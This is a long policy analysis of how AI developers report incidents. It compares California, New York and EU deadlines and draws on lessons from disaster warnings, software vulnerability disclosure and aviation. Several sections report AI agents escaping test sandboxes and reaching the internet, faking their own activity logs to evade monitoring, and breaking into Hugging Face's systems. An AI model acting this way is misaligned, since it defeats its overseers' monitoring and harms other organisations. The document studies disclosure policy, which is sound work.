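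OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September, or a little over two a day. The company reports far more often where the content itself is illegal. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. A reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image from the image alone, but judging a threat means guessing what someone will do.

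OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo points out, it gave no earlier total for comparison and did not disclose how many of the 200 led to arrests or charges. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any particular figures. Outsiders would need to know how many referrals involved no threat to judge where the threshold should be, and OpenAI can learn that only if the police tell it.

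## Reporting laws and voluntary deadlines for AI incidents

OpenAI decided for itself whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account and when to tell the public about Hugging Face. Laws in California and the European Union now take some of these decisions away from AI developers, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws would have required very little in the cases described so far. They apply mainly after serious harm, and the reports go confidentially to government offices.

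### The main rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

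The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines for reports under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta declined.

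| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, the police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
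| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority that supervises the market |

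The rules also differ in how much the public sees and how much a company can lose by ignoring them.

| Rule | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An anonymised yearly summary | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Yearly reports from a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
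| Article 55 | No automatic publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73 | No automatic publication | Set by each member state | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

California's penalty is small for the companies it targets. A large developer under SB 53 has revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that fine would be 0.005%, while the European maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report.

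New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay would matter little for the cases here, because a chatbot or coding agent is not usually high-risk unless someone builds it into one of the listed uses.

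Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could eventually have to report the same event to three states and the EU. California and New York both let a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead (the law firm Davis Polk describes New York's version).

### What counts as an incident in California

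SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this leads to death or injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
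4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

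The Tumbler Ridge attack would not count as a critical safety incident, because the attacker killed or injured 35 people, which is below the threshold, and did so in person. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally count either, because the developer has not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. The 24-hour rule applies only when the danger comes from an existing critical safety incident, so a user telling a chatbot about plans to shoot people does not trigger it.

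The law also requires little detail in a report. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the model was in internal use. If it learns more later, it "may" amend the report. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and SB 53 would not require a company that made a similar omission to amend its report. The omission could violate the law's separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but most omissions would not concern a risk that large.

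### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents injured no one, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not apply because it covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The first reason omits the law's fourth category of incident, which requires no injury. The second is too broad, because the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

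The fourth category arguably did apply. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. They also carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is on the law's list of dangerous conduct. It is much less clear that this conduct showed a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. The office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

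On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company had once opposed the law but now wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

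OpenAI's new definition of an incident matters more than the extension to unreleased models, because SB 53's reporting duty already applies to any frontier model, released or not. Developers must also disclose in the report whether the model was in internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside SB 53's duty mainly because it caused too little harm. OpenAI's definition would cover it, and probably also the case of the Claude model that reached a company's live database. The definition might not cover the 17,000 posts on a German wiki if the agents exposed nothing confidential there.

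State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have asked about the agents that staff saw on the internet in May, even if nobody thought the sighting was reportable.

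The gap was still a concern in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. The report supports SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. That approach depends heavily on incident reports, because without them the state learns mostly what companies choose to publish.

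Although OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The prospect of a lawsuit may make developers more careful, but this suit came four months after the intrusion, too late to warn anyone about it.

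### Europe's deadlines and the exemption for prototypes

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a death or serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. An AI system can cause these harms indirectly. The code of practice sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

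- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A company that has signed the code must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face intrusion left out what staff had seen in May and June. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have filed an equally incomplete first report, but would have had to keep updating it.

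These rules could also require OpenAI to report a user's suicide in Europe within 10 days of learning that ChatGPT's replies contributed to it. But the company might not learn this until the family found the conversations, perhaps months later.

The rules are weaker for models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI says the more capable of its two models in the Hugging Face attack was such a prototype. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may therefore not apply to that model, which carried out most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a prototype, so OpenAI may have been required to report the model's part in the attack to Europe.

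The exemption usually makes sense because developers build and discard many experimental models, and most never affect anyone outside the company. But it makes little sense once a prototype has broken into another company's servers. Hugging Face had to change the same passwords whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model.

### Older American rules and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model before it causes concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Two older kinds of rules cover some incidents.

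Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They have to describe its nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The disclosure is public, unlike a report under SB 53. But a large company doesn't have to disclose an incident that is trivial to its investors, even if it is serious for the people whose data it exposed, and privately owned developers don't have to file.

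Listed companies also describe their risks in regular filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyses more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and finds that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. A customer cannot learn from a statement that AI "may" cause cyberattacks whether one has happened, so the increase is weak evidence of how openly companies report incidents.

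All 50 states have laws requiring companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. These laws come closest to a warning because the people notified can change a password or watch a bank account. They do not cover an agent that escapes from a test without exposing personal data. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the duty to notify may also fall on the breached company, which may not know whose agent it was.

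A developer can therefore discover alarming behaviour in a test and have no clear duty to tell anyone, so a company's silence is poor evidence that its models behave well. When KQED published its report in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Meta disclosed its own incidents within weeks. The day before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

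Merken and Scarcella report that Congress was considering two kinds of remedy in September. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that they had done so.

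The first bill would fill the larger gap, because it would require reports even when no one has been hurt. But it is hard to decide how much developers should report, because they deliberately provoke their models into misbehaving. In April, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to try. If every such attempt produced a report, officials would have to find the few important ones among thousands of routine test results. It would be better to require a report when a model's behaviour surprises the people running the test or reaches anything outside it. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in May met both conditions.

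### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI's disclosure process, which it announced on 16 September, doesn't require any harm. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin describe:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
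- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations.

An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it leans towards disclosure when it is unsure how important an incident is. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard. Outsiders cannot fine OpenAI for missing its targets, and Fried and Sabin mention no limit on how long reviewers may take to choose a track.

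The process is better designed than the laws to address one of OpenAI's failures. The team that saw agents on the internet in May would now have an obvious place to report it, without having to decide whether 50 people might die. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff whose work involves serious safety incidents, but the channel is for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. Those reports have to reach the company's directors only once a quarter, and the intrusion began 46 days after the May sighting.

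The slowest track is the weakest part of the process because it is meant for complex incidents involving other organisations, which may be the ones that most need a quick response. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating and can contact an affected company privately at any time, but neither step has a fixed deadline. It contacted Hugging Face privately on the day it made the connection.

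### The same deadlines counted from May and from July

The table applies each rule to the Hugging Face case to show how much the length of a deadline matters, assuming the rule had been in force and had covered the agents' behaviour. It gives the last permitted date for a report if the count started when an OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet, and if it started when the company connected the intrusion with its models.

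| Deadline | Counted from 26 May | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 29 May | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days for a cyberattack | 31 May | 25 July |
| OpenAI, 6 business days | 3 June | 28 July |
| SB 53, 15 days | 10 June | 4 August |
| OpenAI, 12 business days | 11 June | 5 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before every date in the right-hand column, so none of these deadlines would have made it disclose sooner if the count had started on 20 July. If the count had started in May, even the longest deadline would have required a report 30 days before the intrusion began. New York's and California's deadlines are 12 days apart, but in this case the choice of which event starts the count moves the due date by 55 days.

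Short deadlines are still useful when a company understands an incident at once but would rather keep quiet, as Cruise did with the press, because such a company could use every day the law allows. But when a company has not understood what its staff saw, the deadline has to start from an event that staff can recognise. The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles does this better than the newer AI laws, since its deadline starts as soon as a company has notice of a crash, verified or not. Model misbehaviour has no equally simple event to start a deadline, but "an agent reached the internet from a machine that should be isolated" would be a good one to begin with.

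### Reports filed and warnings given

California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state has not published how many reports it has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none filed so far.

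At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She said none of the leading companies had met the law's thresholds for a report when it passed. A company with no qualifying incident can comply without filing a report. A yearly summary that recorded no incidents would not show whether companies were complying, because it would look the same if they had hidden some.

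Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. OpenAI could have mentioned its escaping agents in such a summary if it had assessed them as a catastrophic risk. The government also learned about the Hugging Face intrusion without a legal deadline. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

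A report to an agency becomes a warning only if the agency passes it on or acts on it. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. The office or the attorney general may then send the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office has no duty to warn a company whose systems are at risk or another developer running similar tests, and no power under SB 53 to stop a test.

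If OpenAI had filed a confidential report by 10 June, an official in Sacramento could have known about the agents a month before they attacked Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to call Hugging Face to tell it to look for exposed tokens. Government offices also don't always use the information they receive. Fukushima Prefecture deleted most of the radiation forecasts it received by email. A confidential report works better when the recipient has the expertise to understand it and the power to act, as the California DMV did once it learned what the Cruise car had done.

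SB 53's 24-hour rule comes closer to a warning, because the developer has to choose and notify an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. The yearly summary is much less useful as a warning because it combines incidents and removes the companies' names. A business that reads it in January may not be able to tell whether any of the incidents involved a model it uses.

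## Reasons for holding information back, and how well they stand up

The new reporting laws still let AI developers decide most of what they tell the public and when. The usual reasons for waiting are much older than AI. Researchers have studied some of them in tornadoes, air raids and nuclear accidents, and the software and aviation industries have developed working rules to deal with others.

### Panic

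Officials fear panic, in which frightened people hurt themselves or one another trying to escape. Sociologists have looked for it in disasters for decades and have rarely found it. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) quotes E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, who could recall only "a very few marginal instances" in nearly 700 field studies. In a Kentucky nightclub fire that killed 165 people in 1977, most customers in the main room queued calmly until smoke and flames came in. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

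Warnings about nuclear plants don't usually cause panic, according to Mileti and Peek (2000) in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, a review of the research. Panic requires a closed space, an obvious and immediate threat of death, and an exit that not everyone can reach in time. A town with several hours' notice of a plume does not meet these conditions. People who hear a first warning mostly look for more information, by calling relatives or turning on the television.

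Many emergency professionals still expect the public to panic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter et al., 2019) argues that this belief leads agencies to restrict information, which makes the public more anxious. The disputed remark about "unnecessary confusion" at Japan's science ministry would fit this pattern.

A better reason for caution is that even people who stay calm may leave when they would be safer at home. This happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted. More than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave. Some of them were probably keeping their families together, since the advice covered only pregnant women and young children near the plant. Unnecessary evacuation can be deadly, as it was for frail patients in Fukushima.

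But secrecy seems to make this problem worse. Clarke reports that the utility at Three Mile Island had held back how serious the accident was to "ease the level of panic and concern". In a later survey, 83% of those who evacuated gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason for leaving. Sekiya argues that people outside an evacuation zone are justified in leaving if they cannot get accurate information. Mileti and Peek recommend that a warning also tell people who are safe that they are safe, and why.

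Few AI warnings would involve evacuation, but a warning that a bank's AI system had exposed customers' accounts might start a run on the bank. Research on fires is little help in that case, because depositors who withdraw early can end up better off than those who wait.

### False alarms

A warning that proves wrong may lead people to ignore the next one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

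The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed casualties from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A false alarm rate one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

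Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after recent warnings. Their model implies that if half the people in one county act on a warning, about 45% would do so in an otherwise similar county with a false alarm rate 10 percentage points higher. But residents did not seem to know their county's rate. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although the official rate was above 50% in most areas. It is hard to see how a rate that people have not noticed changes what they do, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

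*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reported a larger set of surveys, covering more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, and found no such effect. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, found that people who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate.

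So the effect may be substantial or may not exist. People also lose trust in an agency that fails to warn them of a real danger. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the weather service. According to Sekiya, distrust spread after Fukushima from nuclear engineers to scientists in general, including meteorologists.

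Agencies can limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining it. Mileti and Peek think an explained false alarm can even help people respond better to the next warning. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted soon afterwards, in which most were still willing to follow such alerts. This was the country's first public earthquake alert, so the survey cannot show how people would react to repeated false alarms.

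In an experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

People can still tire of frequent warnings. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study of more than 3,000 air raid alerts that used location data from 17 million phones. The alerts saved many lives, but people responded less as the war went on. A stronger response could have prevented 8% to 15% of casualties.

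For AI incidents, this argument supports limiting who receives warnings rather than how many are sent. A company's security team can check a warning that would mean nothing to most of the public. Suppose that three out of four such warnings are false and that each warning takes four hours to check. The team would spend 16 hours for each real warning, much less than the work Hugging Face had to do after its break-in.

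### Details that would help an attacker

Publishing an unfixed software flaw may help criminals exploit it, whereas nobody can use a map of a radioactive plume to make the plume worse. Security researchers therefore use *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the rules, which the team has since updated:

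| Situation | When the technical details become public |
|---|---|
| The maker fixes the flaw within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| The maker commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline | By day 120 |
| No fix is ready or due within those 14 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | The maker gets 7 days instead of 90 |

The extra 30 days give users time to install the fix. The deadline exists because Google's researchers had let makers choose the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, so keeping a flaw secret does not necessarily keep users safe. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, according to Project Zero's own figures. This does not show how many they would have fixed without a deadline, but one company responded 40% faster over seven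 years.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also published a bare notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry in the team's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that the team told Microsoft about a Windows flaw on 5 October 2026 and that Microsoft fixed it eight days later. An attacker learns almost nothing from such an entry, because all complex software has flaws. But a phone maker that uses another company's component learns that a fix is probably coming.

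Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, objects that a notice could alarm people for no reason if it doesn't say how serious the flaw is. The criticism is fair, and adding a rough severity rating would address most of it without helping attackers much.

AI developers could use the same division. In May 2026, OpenAI could have warned other developers that its agents had reached the internet, without describing how they got out. The seven-day rule fits this case better than the 90-day one because agents were already using the weakness.

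A warning about a weakness in an AI model is sometimes much closer to instructions for exploiting it than a warning about a software flaw is. OpenAI's disclosure that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations was useful to parents, but anyone who wanted to get around the safeguards could also learn from it to keep talking. A developer may also be unable to fix such a weakness within 90 days. The warning was still worth publishing, because persistent users could easily find the weakness themselves and parents could not.

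### Investigations that are not finished

Early accounts of an accident are often wrong, and a company may reasonably want to understand what happened before describing it. Aviation investigators deal with this by reporting in stages. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, they normally send other countries and the UN's aviation agency a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the full report within a year. They must pass on anything they find that directly affects safety as soon as they can.

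The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show how much difference the stages can make.

| Date | Event | Days after the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air flight crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November | The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), orders airlines to give crews instructions for a faulty sensor reading | 9 |
| 28 November | Indonesian investigators publish their preliminary report | 30 |
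| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
| 25 October 2019 | Indonesian investigators publish their final report | 361 |

The early notices gave pilots and regulators something to act on four months before the second crash, whereas the final report came seven months after it. But a quick warning is not much use if the people who receive it do too little, and the notices did not prevent the second crash. The FAA's order described the symptoms and what pilots should do, but did not name the software that had pushed the first plane's nose down, and the planes kept flying.

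Preliminary reports can also mislead. In June 2025 an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. A month later, the preliminary report revealed that the engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position. It also described one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denying that he had. Some news outlets soon blamed the captain, although investigators had drawn no conclusion about who or what had moved the switches.

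The position of the switches was useful to other airlines, and within days India's regulator ordered them to inspect the locks on similar switches. The pilots' exchange gave other airlines nothing to check, so publishing it could have waited. An AI developer could likewise begin by publishing whatever others need to check, and leave out who was at fault until it knows.

Mileti and Peek advise officials to be definite even about what they do not know. When the facts change, they say, officials should repeat what they said before, then explain what has changed and why. An AI developer following this advice might write: "Agents in one of our tests reached the internet. We do not yet know how. Check that your own test machines have no outside connection. We will update this notice on Friday."

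Hugging Face similarly announced its break-in without knowing which model was responsible. Cruise, by contrast, told reporters as fact that its car had stopped immediately.

### Lawsuits and competitors

Companies rarely give fear of lawsuits or lost business as their reason for delay, but it may be the most important one. A developer that describes its own failure gives lawyers evidence and makes quieter competitors look safer. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion four months after the company disclosed it. The state may well be right to sue, but the lawsuit could make other developers more reluctant to disclose incidents.

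A simple example shows the incentive. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost sales. Hiding it costs nothing if it stays secret and $100 million if it comes out. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below this level:

$10 million ÷ $100 million = 10%

California's fine for a large developer that fails to report is at most $1 million. Adding that to the cost of discovery lowers the level only slightly:

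$10 million ÷ $101 million = 9.9%

Halving the cost of an honest report would do much more:

$5 million ÷ $100 million = 5%

American aviation took this last option after a crash in 1974. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

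The FAA then set up a system for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The FAA does not use a report to punish the pilot who sent it. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within 10 days, did not break the rules deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

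In the United States, an airline that promptly reports its own violation, stops it and fixes the cause can usually avoid a fine. The law also keeps accident investigators' official conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts that the investigators' staff collect, so an injured passenger can still sue.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who made the mistake, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a competitor could often guess which one had sent a report. The airlines' arrangement would probably work better because it doesn't depend on anonymity, but it should not protect a company that gives regulators an incomplete account, as Cruise did.

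Competition can also distort whose flaws get reported. Schneier points out that Google benefits when Project Zero's notices reduce trust in its competitors' products. The public list is somewhat reassuring, because five of the six flaws it showed as unfixed past their deadlines on 3 November 2026 were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Which facts can wait

These arguments justify delaying the release of particular facts, but rarely of a whole warning. The periods below are adapted from software and aviation, and other lengths could be reasonable.

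| Information | Who should have it at once | When the public should have it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, in a sentence, and what to check or avoid | Anyone who can still prevent harm | At once if members of the public can act on it; otherwise within about a week |
| Technical details that would let someone repeat an attack | Whoever can fix the weakness | 30 days after a fix, or after 90 days without one; sooner if someone is already using it |
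| The cause, and who was at fault | The regulator, as investigators learn it | A first account within 30 days, marked as unfinished, and a full one in about a year |
| A worst-case forecast with no measurements behind it | Experts who can check it | As soon as someone has written an explanation, which should take hours |
| A user's private messages about violence | The police, if human reviewers are seriously worried | Normally never |

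The last row is a compromise between privacy and the need to stop an attack. Fear of lawsuits does not justify any of the delays in the table, because the people at risk gain nothing from waiting, but it is a reason to protect companies that report honestly.

It is not always obvious who can still prevent harm. In May 2026 OpenAI could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face in July, though it could have worked out which other developers were running similar tests. Japanese officials had an easier task on 15 March 2011, because they could see on a map which towns lay north-west of the plant.

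## How much harm a delay causes, from hours to years

Waiting 90 days can be reasonable for the details of a software flaw, but families in Tsushima on 15 March 2011 had about eight hours before the plume arrived. The cost of a delay depends mostly on who makes decisions while it lasts. The formula below is a rough tool devised for comparing these cases, not an established measure:

avoidable harm = people deciding × chance of reaching them × chance they choose differently × (harm avoided − harm added)

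- *People deciding* are those who make a relevant choice between the time the information could have gone out and the time it did.
- *Chance of reaching them* is the share who would have received the information in a form they could understand.
- *Chance they choose differently* is the share of those reached who would have changed their plans. Someone who was leaving anyway doesn't count.
- *Harm avoided* is the average for everyone who changes plans, including people who would never have been hurt.
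- *Harm added* is what the new choice costs them, such as the radiation on a different road.

### The value of information

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before choosing the value of information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It compares two ways of choosing:

value of choosing now = the highest, among the options, of Σ (probability of each finding × value of the option given that finding)

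value of learning first = Σ (probability of each finding × value of the best option given that finding)

Someone who learns the situation before choosing can pick the best option for it, rather than one option for every possible situation. Learning first is therefore never worse on average, and it is better whenever some possible finding would change the choice.

Suppose a plume is equally likely to go north or north-west, and anyone in its path receives 6 mSv. A family that has to guess which road to take receives 3 mSv on average. A perfect forecast prevents all of that dose, and a forecast that is right four times out of five prevents 1.8 mSv of it, leaving 1.2 mSv. But if the family has to leave and only one road is open, even a perfect forecast cannot reduce its dose.

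The theorem assumes that learning takes no time, money or effort, that people draw the right conclusion and act on it, and that finding out doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the last assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it, which shows that it was dry but also uses it up. Real warnings can break all these assumptions. A security team spends hours checking a warning, a resident may misread a map, and thousands of cars can block the road that a forecast recommends.

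The theorem is also about averages, so accurate information can still make the result worse in a particular case, as a warning about the north-west might have done on 12 March. The formula subtracts any harm that information causes in these ways.

Researchers have used a similar chain of factors for floods. Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao (2006), in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, surveyed flooded households in England and found that only 38% had received any warning. Household contents made up about 52% of the potential damage, and people could move about 41% of those contents. Households with at least eight hours' notice saved 71% of what was at risk. Warnings therefore prevented only a small share of the total damage:

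52% × 41% × 38% × 71% = 5.75%

The result was 4.46% with less than eight hours' notice. The longer notice helped, but reaching more households would have helped more, since 62% had no warning.

Even the 5.75% overstates the effect of warnings, because households without a warning also saved belongings by using their own judgement. They saved £1,552 worth on average, compared with £2,373 for households that received a warning, so the warning itself explains at most about a third of what the warned households saved. Namie's mayor likewise decided to leave Tsushima on 15 March without a forecast.

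Harm avoided is often the hardest factor to estimate. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* cites an analysis of Europe's flood-warning system that estimated the benefit at 4 to 409 euros for each euro spent. The range was that wide mainly because the avoided losses were uncertain. Estimates of the harm avoided in AI incidents are unlikely to be more precise.

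### Tsushima and Iitate

About 1,500 people may still have been in Tsushima when the plume arrived. Suppose that a broadcast on the morning of 15 March had reached 60% of them, and that half of those reached had left earlier than they did. A night indoors at the highest dose rate measured in Namie would have given each of them about 2 mSv. They were going to Nihonmatsu anyway, so leaving half a day earlier would have added almost no harm:

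1,500 × 60% × 50% = 450 people, each spared about 2 mSv

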